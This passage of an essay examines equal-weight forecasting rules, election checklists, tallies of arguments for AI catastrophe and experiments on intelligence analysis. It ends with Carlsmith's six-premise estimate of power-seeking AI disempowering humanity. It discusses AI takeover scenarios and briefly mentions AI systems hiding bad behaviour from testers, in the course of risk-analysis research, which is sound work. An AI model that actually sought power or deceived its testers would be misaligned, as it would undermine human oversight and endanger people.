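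### How much data fitted weights need

Fitted weights lose accuracy on new cases because they fit chance patterns in the sample as well as real relationships. In the Illinois data, a regression with 10 predictors and 90 students had a validity of 0.69 for the students used to fit it and 0.57 for new ones. Dawes put the minimum for fitted weights at 15 or 20 observations per predictor, and the Illinois data had nine. The psychiatric data had 78 observations per predictor (861 patients and 11 test scores), and there fitted weights clearly outperformed equal weights.

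A standard approximation shows where such a threshold comes from. With n observations and k predictors, errors in the fitted weights cost about (1 − R²)k/n of the outcome's variance in new cases. Equal weights cost R²(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between the equal-weight sum and the best sum. The two losses are the same when

n/k = (1 − R²) / (R²(1 − c²))

If R is 0.5 and c is 0.9, fitted weights need about 16 observations per predictor to outperform equal weights. If c is 0.98, they need about 76. The threshold therefore rises as the maximum gets flatter, which may be why later estimates are higher. *Do econometric models provide more accurate forecasts when they are more conservative?* (Graefe, Green and Armstrong, 2015) reports that in 2004 Jason Dana and Dawes tested five social science data sets and many artificial ones, and found equal weights better whenever there were fewer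 than 100 observations per predictor.

Investment is an extreme case because past returns are noisy and there are many assets to weigh. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes a 2009 study in which Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal estimated that an analyst choosing among 50 assets would need five centuries of data to reliably outperform an equal split among them.

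Wainer reports that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth recommended equal weights in 1975 because they don't have to be estimated from data and a few outliers can't distort them, but preferred fitted weights when a large sample shows that the true weights differ. Wainer would use equal weights even then, since he thought the loss was always slight. The psychiatric data support Einhorn and Hogarth, because a drop in validity from 0.46 to 0.34 cuts the variance explained from 21% to 12%, which is a large loss. Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu (2010), in *A Constrained Linear Estimator for Multiple Regression*, treat equal weights as an inconsistent estimator, meaning one that does not settle on the true values however much data comes in.

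*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) puts regression and tallying in one family. Its model starts with a prior that each weight has a known sign and is probably small, then updates on the data. With a very weak prior, the result is close to ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink toward zero, but their ratios approach 1. In the limit, the prior is too strong for any data to change, and the model just counts which option has more predictors in its favor.

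Parpart and her colleagues ran the whole family of models on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to show the strength of simple rules, on topics from house prices to how long mammals sleep. They trained each model on 10, 20 or 115 paired comparisons and tested it on the rest. Models between the two extremes did best in all 20 data sets, at every training size. Regression also beat the tally when both had the correct signs. The tally had done better in earlier studies because each method had to learn the signs from a small sample, and regression got some of them wrong.

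There is no training data for AI catastrophe, so every model in this family relies on its prior, under which the expected weights are all equal. A tally is therefore the right rule for someone who knows the sign of each consideration but nothing about their relative strength. People who study AI usually think they know something about relative strength, and they would have to discard that information to use a tally. Dawes's results with random weights suggest that they might lose little accuracy by doing so, at least if no consideration is many times stronger than the others.

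### When the conditions fail

Dawes and Wainer set out conditions for using equal weights. The forecaster must have the right predictors, know the sign of each and put them on a common scale. Each predictor must be conditionally monotone, meaning that more of it always points the same way whatever the values of the others. The predictors must also not be strongly negatively correlated. The four uncorrelated predictors with validities of 0.3, whose sum has a validity of 0.60, can show how much validity is lost when each condition fails.

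Adding four predictors unrelated to the outcome lowers the unweighted list's validity from 0.60 to 1.2/√8 = 0.42. A regression with enough data would give them weights near zero and lose almost no validity. In 1972 Dawes said the next problem he wanted to solve was when to stop adding variables. For uncorrelated predictors, this can be calculated from the formula. A fifth item improves the original four-item list only if its own validity is above 0.14. An author who adds every consideration they can think of to a list about AI may therefore be making it worse.

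Giving a predictor the wrong sign does more damage than including an irrelevant one. Reversing one of the four predictors halves the validity from 0.60 to 0.30, and reversing two makes it zero. Leaving out the doubtful predictor lowers it much less, since three correct ones have a validity of 0.52. In this example, keeping a doubtful predictor improves validity on average only if its sign is more than 73% likely to be right. Wainer advises forecasters to drop any predictor whose direction they don't know. That would remove many items from most lists about AI, because people disagree about whether, for example, releasing a model's weights to the public makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

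Items are easy to put on a common scale when there are many cases. Viable applicants to the Oregon department had examination scores between 500 and 800 and grade averages between 3.0 and 4.0, so adding the raw numbers would have amounted to ranking them by examination score alone. Standardizing fixes this, but calculating a standard deviation requires a population of applicants. Sometimes the items share a natural unit. Dawes and a colleague predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. Of 30 happy couples, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Considerations about AI have neither a population nor a natural unit, so coding them all as +1 or −1 simply assumes a common scale.

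Some failures of monotonicity are easy to repair. A bigger crew speeds up the school wing until the workers get in one another's way, so the principal could score "close to the ideal crew size" instead of "large crew". Failures are harder to repair when the sign of one consideration's effect depends on another consideration. Giving more computing power to the leading AI developer might lower the risk if that developer is careful and raise it if the developer is reckless. In the extreme case, two predictors are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the outcome is their product. Together they determine the outcome, but every weighted sum of them, including the equally weighted one, has zero validity.

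### Negative correlation and the Denver bullet

The flat maximum does not hold when predictors are negatively correlated. The correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), where r is the correlation between X and Y. It is 0.80 when r is zero, 0.50 when r is −0.5, and zero when r is −0.8. At r = −0.8, two people who agree on the predictors and their signs can therefore produce unrelated rankings.

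Negative correlations are common when people choose among good options, because options that are bad in every respect have already dropped out. Dawes's main policy example is such a choice. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were more likely to stop a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to defend its bullet.

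The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and got three criteria: stopping effectiveness, a low chance of serious injury and a low chance of harm to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on how important each criterion was, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. The bullet they found was more effective than the existing one, and less likely to injure than either the existing one or the one the police chief had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

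The equal weights only partly explain the success. Dawes mentions in a footnote that for all but eight of the bullets, some other bullet was both more effective and less harmful, and that any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. Among those eight, a more effective bullet was necessarily more harmful, so the final choice did depend on the weights. The experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were also almost perfectly correlated, so the equal weights in effect counted harm twice and effectiveness once.

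The Denver case also had no outcome to predict. Nobody measured whether the new bullet led to fewer deaths, but the method succeeded in getting people who had been arguing to accept the result. Dawes recommends equal weights for such cases, as when a department wants to admit students who will flourish over a whole career but can't wait 20 years to see who does. A checklist for AI catastrophe could also help people who disagree, by making them settle what to count before they argue about the answer. That would be useful even if nobody could show that the total was accurate.

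### Why the ellipses do not settle the matter for chains

The last row of Dawes's table may seem to show that equal weights work even when the true rule involves multiplication. It comes from a 1961 experiment in which Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson showed people ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and grayness. Each ellipse had a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k were its scores on the three dimensions. Participants estimated each ellipse's value and then learned the right answer. Their estimates had an average validity of 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the sum of the three scores.

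The figure is high because of the form of the rule. If the three scores are independent and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, each can be written as its average, 3.5, plus a deviation. The value of an ellipse is then a constant, plus 7 times the sum of the three deviations, plus the products of the deviations in pairs. Those products are small in comparison and uncorrelated with the sum, so the value and the plain sum of the scores correlate 0.97, as in the table.

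A chained estimate multiplies all its terms, and a sum can track that product poorly. With the same scores from 1 to 6, the sum correlates 0.89 with the product ijk. For six stages whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between sum and product is only 0.66. The worst errors occur when one stage is near zero. Five stages at 90% and one at 1% add up to 4.51, while six stages at 60% add up to 3.6. But the first chain has a probability of 0.6% and the second 4.7%, so the sum ranks them in the wrong order. A chain has no equivalent of the jk term, which allows an ellipse with a size near zero to still have a high value.

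Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so in one sense a chain is also a linear rule. But on the log scale a stage at 1% counts about 44 times as much as a stage at 90%, and a tally that scores each stage +1 or −1 removes that difference.

Dawes had considered an even harder case in 1972, in which an outcome happens only if two predictors are both above a threshold. If the forecaster measures the predictors perfectly, a sum is a poor substitute for that rule. As measurement error grows, the best boundary between the two outcomes becomes nearly straight, and a sum does almost as well. This favors tallies for AI, where estimates of each stage are very rough. Someone who can't tell a 1% stage from a 30% one should not rule out the outcome because of that stage alone. But this argument doesn't apply when the evidence about a stage is strong, as it is when the only steel supplier has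 gone bankrupt.

### Equal weights in election forecasts

US presidential elections provide a test of equal weights on a question with few past cases. Economists and political scientists have published models that predict the vote from facts such as economic growth and the president's popularity. In *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, Graefe (2015) replaced the fitted weights in nine of these models with equal ones. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, equal weights gave a lower error for six of the nine models, and the average error fell by 5%.

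Andreas Graefe then put all 27 variables from the nine models into a single equal-weight index. Its average error in predicting the final vote shares was 1.3 percentage points, 29% lower than that of the most accurate regression model. So the larger gain came from using more information, and equal weights made that possible. A regression can't estimate 27 weights from a couple of dozen elections, because many different sets of weights would fit the data perfectly.

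Graefe and colleagues tested 18 election-forecasting models from nine countries. A typical model had three variables and data from 16 elections, or about five observations per variable. Equalizing the weights reduced the error by 10%. Shrinking all the weights toward zero without making them more alike did not help. An index of all the variables reduced the error by 26%. These are good results for such a crude method, though forecasters had chosen the variables after seeing the results of many of the elections.

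An even simpler rule uses no economic data. Graefe and Armstrong (2012), in *Forecasting Elections from Voters' Perceptions of Candidates' Ability to Handle Issues*, counted the issues on which voters rated each candidate more highly and predicted that the candidate with the higher count would win the popular vote. This rule was right in nine of the ten elections from 1972 to 2008.

All these methods begin with published statistics or polls, so two people who apply them will get the same inputs.

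### The Keys to the White House

The historian Allan Lichtman devised a checklist in 1981 that depends much more on judgment. His Keys to the White House are 13 statements, each of which favors the party in power if true. If six or more are false, that party is predicted to lose. Some are about the economy, and others are about matters such as whether the administration has suffered a foreign or military failure. *The Keys to the White House*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes that the system therefore relies heavily on the knowledge and skill of whoever applies it.

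American University's *Harris or Trump?* (2024) announced Lichtman's September 2024 forecast that Kamala Harris would win, but Donald Trump won. Counting that miss, Lichtman has been right in nine of the eleven elections since 1984. Coin flips would do at least that well about 3% of the time, but some of those elections, such as Ronald Reagan's landslide in 1984, were easy to predict without a special method.

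There is also a dispute about what the keys predict. In 2000 Lichtman picked Al Gore, who won the popular vote but lost the presidency, and The Postrider's *Allan Lichtman Says He Changed What the 13 Keys Predicted for 2016* reports that he took credit on the grounds that the keys predicted the popular vote. In 2016 he picked Trump, who won the presidency but lost the popular vote, and took credit for that too. The keys were wrong in 2000 and 2024 if they predict the presidency, and in 2016 and 2024 if they predict the popular vote. Either way the record is nine out of eleven, and it reaches ten only if the standard changes between elections.

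In an interview, Lichtman said his 2024 prediction failed because the keys assume a rational, pragmatic electorate, and that assumption no longer held (FOX 5 DC, *Allan Lichtman made the wrong presidential prediction in 2024*, 2024). If he is right, the checklist failed because the world had changed since he made it. Such change is a greater danger for checklists about AI, because few people expect AI's future to closely resemble the past.

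Others blamed the scoring. Working Immigrants' *The Lichtman test and the Trump victory* (2024) scored the same 13 keys as seven for Trump and six for Harris, enough for a Trump victory. It counted ten keys as settled by mid-October, six of them for Harris, and gave the remaining three, including the one about foreign or military failure, to Trump. The post appeared after the election, so it is weak evidence that the keys would have worked if scored better. It does show that two people can apply the same list and cut-off to the same events and get different winners.

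Equal weights keep a forecaster's preferences out of the weighting, but those preferences can still affect which items the forecaster marks as true. Burgess counted parole factors that were recorded in a file. Deciding whether competition between AI developers is "intense", or whether current safety methods are "promising", requires more judgment, as does Lichtman's item on foreign or military failure. Changing a single answer moves a tally by two points, which can reverse a close result.

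## Counting arguments for and against AI catastrophe

The predictors in Dawes's studies were mostly measurements, such as test scores, whereas the items in a tally about AI are arguments. Someone has to decide whether "developers will race one another" counts as one item, whether it points toward catastrophe, and whether it is different from the other items on the list.

### Ten arguments and twenty counterarguments

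AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, has ten entries. Three concern AI systems that outdo people. People may build highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. AI may come to dominate humans through superior abilities, as humans dominate other animals. Or people may lose control by handing over most decisions because AI decides better than they do.

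Three more arguments concern the pace and scale of change: events may move too fast for people to steer, AI may speed up the development of other dangerous technologies, and anything with very large effects is more likely to have very bad ones. The remaining four are that AI could give some people the power to create a future others would find catastrophic, that developers do not understand how the systems they build work internally, that AI may intensify harmful competition, and that experts take the risk seriously.

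Counting the entries gives a score of +10. But Grace and her co-authors also give counterarguments under each entry, 20 in all, and scoring each of those as −1 brings the total to −10.

Neither total makes sense. The +10 comes from a list that by design contains only arguments for the risk, so independent reasons for optimism, such as Carlsmith's point that weaker systems will probably misbehave first, have no entry of their own. The −10 comes from counting each rebuttal as evidence for the opposite conclusion. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. If that defeats the comparison between AI and a superior species, the entry should score 0, because the rebuttal gives no positive reason to think that AI will be safe.

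The number of entries is also partly arbitrary. Grace and her co-authors warn that the ten arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence. They also warn that "line of reasoning" is vague, so readers may disagree about which entries are equivalent. A reader who thinks the three arguments about superior AI are one argument in different words would count eight entries. The entry on expert opinion probably overlaps with the other nine, because experts form their opinions partly by thinking about those arguments.

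### How far single arguments moved people

Grace and Young also ran a small, informal survey to see how the arguments affected Americans. They polled about 570 people over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

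In the main round, 65% of participants did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%. If that means percentage points, the average went from 24% to 25.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.07. Ten independent arguments of that strength would only double the odds. But how far an argument moves people is a poor measure of its strength. Each participant also saw only one argument, so the survey did not test how people respond to a whole list.

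Grace and Young's study showed that people's ratings of an argument are hard to interpret. It included a control argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. The presentation also affected people's estimates. In the first round, which listed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

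The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, probably because it cited 5% as an example of a typical expert's estimate, while the median participant started at 11%. The blog version, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, gives a range of 0.4% to 5%, which is even more reassuring. A figure of 5% is a reason for someone who starts at 1% to worry more and for someone who starts at 24% to worry less. A tally has to count each argument as either for or against catastrophe, but which way this one counts depends on what the reader already believes.

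### The case for many weak arguments

Despite these problems, there is a serious case for collecting many arguments. In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, described how he had tried to decide whether philanthropists should work on AI risk by looking for one relatively strong argument for or against. His view kept changing as he learned more. Later evidence seemed to support the views of other people he knew more often than his own, and he came to think that they relied on many weak, largely independent arguments.

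Sinick's main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject at college raises a person's expected earnings. He gave six arguments for it, among them that graduates in these subjects earn more, that many of the best-paid jobs require quantitative skills, and that conventional wisdom supports the claim. Each is open to a reasonable objection. For example, engineering graduates may earn more because they were more able to begin with. If each argument has a 50% chance of failing because of such objections, and the failures are independent, the chance that all six fail is 1/64, or about 1.6%. Sinick recognized that some of the objections overlapped, and settled on about 90% confidence in the claim.

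The calculation proves less than it seems to, because an argument that survives its rebuttal may still be weak, and someone on the other side can do the same calculation. If there are six shaky arguments for a claim and six against, each with an independent 50% chance of failing, there is a 97% chance that at least one survives on each side. Sinick's answer was to list the arguments on both sides and compare them, since a true claim will usually have more and better arguments than its negation. So his method depends on the strength of the arguments as well as their number.

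Counting arguments has the clear advantage of making a person's views more stable. Someone with eight arguments can drop a flawed one and adjust a little, while someone who relies on a single argument has to rethink everything if it fails. That explains why Sinick's views became more stable, but it doesn't show that they became more accurate, since a person can also hold a wrong view for years based on eight bad arguments.

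### From a count to a probability

Suppose that there are five more arguments for catastrophe than against, all independent, and that each argument for it doubles the odds while each argument against halves them. The net effect is to multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32. Someone who started at even odds should now put catastrophe at about 97%. Someone who started at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, should move to 32 to 99, which is about 24%. They agree on the number and strength of the arguments, so counting them again cannot resolve the disagreement.

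The starting odds can also lead to double counting. Someone who starts near 50% because AI resembles the arrival of a more capable species would count that comparison twice if they also gave it a point in the tally.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence can shrink a long list to almost nothing. Think of each argument as a noisy reading of the same truth, with an error whose variance is σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two arguments. The average of n such readings has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent readings has an error variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

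m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so m is the effective number of independent arguments. If the average correlation is 0.5, ten arguments carry as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more arguments of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

The table gives the probability of catastrophe when every argument on the list points toward it and each would double the odds on its own. The last row assumes normally distributed errors, so the total change in log-odds shrinks in the same proportion as the number of arguments.

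| Arguments | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Five, independent | 97% | 24% |
| Ten, independent | 99.9% | 91% |
| Ten, average correlation 0.5 | 78% | 3% |

Nobody can measure ρ for arguments about AI, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Looking for premises that several arguments share is often easier. If Sinick's six arguments fail independently, the chance that all six fail is only 1.6%. If they all depended on one premise with a 50% chance of being false, and failed only when it was false, that chance would be 50%.

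Sinick gave an example of this problem himself. An investor considering a startup finds four encouraging signs: the industry is growing, colleagues recommend the startup, impressive people are joining it, and the project looks good to the investor on its merits. All four are explained by a bubble in the industry, which is a reason not to invest.

People often overlook repetition in their information even when they know exactly where it comes from. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. In one task the true number was 10, and four computers produced independent estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group of participants saw those four numbers. Another group saw the first computer's 12 and its average with each of the other three estimates, which were 10.5, 11 and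 6.

Anyone in the second group could work backwards to the original estimates, so the best answer was 7.75 for both groups. Averaging the four numbers they saw would give 9.88, because the 12 would get five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, always in the direction expected from double counting. Most people in the second group corrected for the repetition either almost completely or hardly at all.

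These participants had passed a test on how the numbers were generated, and tripling the payment for accuracy didn't reduce the bias. But the bias nearly disappeared when there were only two computers, and most people answered correctly when Enke and Zimmermann had them do both versions of the task, which drew their attention to the difference. A person counting arguments about AI might therefore do better by first writing down what each one depends on. This would be harder than the participants' task, because no one can supply a diagram of how experts, essays and arguments about AI have influenced one another.

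### Who writes the list

People can easily produce weak arguments for the side they already favor. Critics of Sinick's approach made this point soon after he proposed it, and added that people hear more arguments for the views of those around them. Someone whose friends all worry about AI will have heard dozens of reasons to worry and perhaps three not to. For that person, comparing the best argument on each side would be a fairer test than comparing the counts.

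Sinick accepted that this was a weakness, though he thought it smaller than it looked. He recommended asking people on the other side for their arguments when the stakes are high, and combining a list with a search for one strong argument. He thought four to eight arguments were usually enough. Opponents can supply arguments one hasn't heard, but they may be just as selective, and a count would then partly measure which side had more time to write.

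The size of the problem depends on how easily a person can find arguments for a false view. Suppose a search for an argument for catastrophe succeeds 90% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 80% of the time if it isn't. Finding an argument then multiplies the odds of catastrophe by only 90/80, or 1.125. Five successful searches multiply them by 1.8, which raises even odds to 64%, compared with 97% if each argument doubled the odds. A failed search is more informative because it happens 10% of the time if catastrophe is coming and 20% if it isn't, which halves the odds. If determined advocates can find an argument for almost anything, their failed searches deserve more attention than the number of arguments they find.

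One way to reduce this freedom is to write down four to eight things that should be true if the claim is true, and only then check them. For example, someone who expects catastrophe might predict that AI systems will hide bad behavior from their testers. This prevents the person from choosing items because they turned out to agree with the conclusion, but each correct prediction should still count only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the claim were false.

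An advocate can also lengthen a list by splitting its items. If one argument that doubles the odds becomes three entries, a reader who gives each entry full strength will multiply the odds by eight instead of two. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and merge three arguments because they share a conclusion. This may discard real evidence, since independent arguments for the same claim also share a conclusion. To tell whether arguments are independent, a reader can check whether a discovery that defeated one would also weaken the others.

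Some evidence suggests that people rate long explanations too highly. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied more than 55,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament, each with a written explanation. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with length (measured by the square root of the word count) at 0.62, but length was essentially unrelated to whether an individual forecast was accurate. A long explanation needn't contain many separate arguments, so this is only indirect evidence about tallies of arguments, but it suggests that readers will give a list of 20 considerations more credit than it deserves.

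### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Sinick's former colleague Holden Karnofsky considered what to do when one strong argument conflicts with many weak ones. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell to find charities that do the most good per dollar, so he had to compare proven programs, such as vaccination, with speculative ones that might have enormous effects.

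In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the world, makes a best guess about each part and accepts the result. A donor might estimate how much a charity improves the odds of space colonization, multiply that by the number of lives colonization would make possible, and discount the result for uncertainty. That number of lives is so large that the charity may rank above a vaccination charity even after several severe discounts.

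In cluster thinking, a person looks at the choice from several perspectives, sees which option each one favors, and weighs the perspectives by how robust they are. Karnofsky calls a perspective robust if more information and thought probably wouldn't change its conclusion. The calculation about space colonization counts only a little in favor of that charity because it is so uncertain. Vaccination may win because it has a better track record, a better organization and more expert support.

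Karnofsky's method limits how far any uncertain model can move the conclusion, however extreme its output. A shaky argument that helping animals is 100,000 times as valuable as fighting poverty gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is 10 times as valuable. Cluster thinking gives considerations different weights, but a strict enough limit turns it into a pure tally. The school's steel backlog divides the odds of opening on time by 20, and each of the other six considerations changes them by a factor of 1.5, which gives a 20% chance. If the principal limits each consideration to a factor of 3, the chance rises to 63%. With a limit of 1.5, all seven count equally and the chance is 77%, the same as in a tally.

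Probability theory gives some support for limiting the effect of a single argument. Suppose a person starts at 50% and then reads an argument that, if sound, makes the chance of AI catastrophe one in a thousand. They think there is a 10% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case they would return to 50%. Their overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. If the argument implied a chance of one in a million, the estimate would be 5.0%. Beyond a certain point, the chance that the argument is wrong matters far more than the number it produces. But the right limit depends on that chance, so it should be loose for an argument that many people have checked. Likewise, if the principal phones the steel supplier and confirms the backlog, there is little reason to limit how much the backlog counts.

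Readers of the essay, several of whom worked on the same questions, objected in the comments. Robert Wiblin imagined scientists discovering that the universe is 10²² times larger than they had thought. A charity that promotes space colonization would already have the highest score for potential impact, so the discovery would not change its rating under cluster thinking. He suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but fails in the cases that matter most. Nick Beckstead made a similar point about a choice with concerns about rudeness and company policy on one side and a far-fetched way to cause a nuclear meltdown on the other. He thought the possibility of a meltdown should be able to settle the choice by itself.

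Karnofsky replied that both styles lead to odd behavior, since each only approximates ideal reasoning, and that sequence thinking also leads to choices that are clearly wrong. Wiblin's and Beckstead's examples are mainly about how to act. A larger universe makes a catastrophe worse without making it more likely, so someone estimating its probability can leave out the stakes until deciding how to act.

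Another criticism does apply to probabilities. Helen Toner observed that cluster thinking looks much like rationalization, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. Beckstead worried about his own tendency to respond that he still had nine arguments left. His remedy was to re-examine the other nine whenever one is seriously weakened. This is good advice for correlated arguments, because the flaw that defeats one may also affect the rest, while a tally would fall by only one point. Karnofsky admitted that he often could not tell a well-founded cluster of views from a rationalized one, and said he gave such views an intermediate weight until he knew more.

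Karnofsky claimed that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, which he distinguished from correct beliefs. A donor can choose vaccination without settling how likely space colonization is. His case therefore gives weaker support to tallies of AI risk, because people often want to know the probability. He also valued sequence thinking for explaining a view to others and for making predictions in radically unfamiliar situations, such as an AI takeover. According to GiveWell, Karnofsky at first resisted other people's views about the most worrying global catastrophic risks because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He later decided that he had underestimated how much research lay behind them.

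### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

The experiments that come closest to testing counting arguments are from intelligence work. Analysts in the United States and Britain learn a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA devised to stop them from favoring their first idea. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates each pair from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and judges the hypothesis with the least evidence against it to be the most likely.

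This rule and a tally can favor different hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favors the second, which has −1 against it rather than −2, although the first has far more support. Ignoring support makes sense for a universal claim such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, but much less sense for a claim about a particular event, because a single fact can seldom rule it out.

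Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to use ACH after a half-day of training, and the other half to work however they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also had 12 facts about the man, such as his age and languages, and the frequency of each characteristic in each tribe. If the facts are independent, Bayes' theorem gives the Conda tribe a probability of 46%, and the others 31%, 15% and 8%.

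Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 in the other group who reached a conclusion. ACH users were much more likely to rank two or more tribes equally, partly because the five-point scale discards detail. Only three ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the analysts who worked without it. Apart from size, the smallest tribe and the Conda fit the 12 facts about equally well, so the Conda are the better answer mainly because they are six times as numerous. Neither ACH nor a tally has a step for starting odds.

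The experiment was in some ways a better test of tallies than of ACH. Despite their training, only five of the 25 ACH users relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up the evidence both for and against. Most analysts in the other group also combined both kinds of evidence. Of the 20 who set out the evidence in a table or list, 16 did so. Dhami and colleagues therefore mostly compared people who had learned one way of scoring evidence with people who had made up their own, and we can learn little from the results about whether either is better than holistic judgment.

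In 2018, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami separately analyzed the probabilities the same analysts gave for the four tribes. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. The average gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have had an average error of 0.33. An analyst who ignored all 12 facts and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of just under 0.10.

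ACH did make analysts far better at judging how useful each fact was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for analysts who didn't use it. Yet ACH users who rated the facts well were hardly any more accurate about the tribes. Einhorn's doctors had the same difficulty with biopsies.

Later experiments studied problems closer to those of AI. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method that guides people through Bayes' theorem step by step. Neither made people more accurate or helped them deal with correlated evidence, and ACH made their probabilities less coherent. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that ACH users in that experiment tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent,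 even more so when the redundancy was easier to see. In Bonn, by contrast, drawing attention to the repetition helped. Perhaps a table with a separate row for each fact encourages people to score each row separately.

Karvetski and Mandel also gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases about criminal suspects. Each case included evidence based on the suspect's criminal record, worded in vague terms such as "likely", and separate reports from two informants, rated for reliability and credibility. ACH again had no advantage over working without a technique. Its users gave weight to evidence that supported both hypotheses equally, and they tended to treat a 50% chance that a statement was true as support for it. Many considerations about AI begin with "AI might", and a person filling in a checklist could easily make the same mistake and give such an item a full point.

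Arithmetic helped the British analysts more than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) did. When Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09. However, averaging random answers reduced the error in those answers by a comparable amount, so much of the gain from averaging came from pulling extreme numbers toward the middle. That works well when the correct probabilities are all between 8% and 46%, as they were for the four tribes in this task, but people disagree about whether the probability of AI catastrophe is anywhere near the middle.

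## Multi-stage estimates of AI catastrophe

Unlike a tally of arguments, a multi-stage estimate gives a probability without separate starting odds. The best-known one for AI catastrophe is in Carlsmith's report. Many other people have since put their own numbers into his stages, which shows where they disagree.

### Six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which are AI systems with three properties. Advanced capability means they outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion. Agentic planning means they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model represents fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. A chess program plans, but it has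 neither of the other two properties.

The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

1. Timelines: it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build and use them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
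4. High-impact failures: some APS systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Catastrophe: the disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplied:

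0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

That is about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The table's last column gives the chance of catastrophe after each premise comes true in turn, if his figures for the later premises stay the same.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true | Chance of catastrophe if they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 8% |
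| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 10% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

Carlsmith based the timelines figure on his own forecast of AI progress and invited readers to substitute theirs. He put the probability for incentives below 100% because collections of narrow systems might do most of what people want from AI, even if none of them plans or understands its situation.

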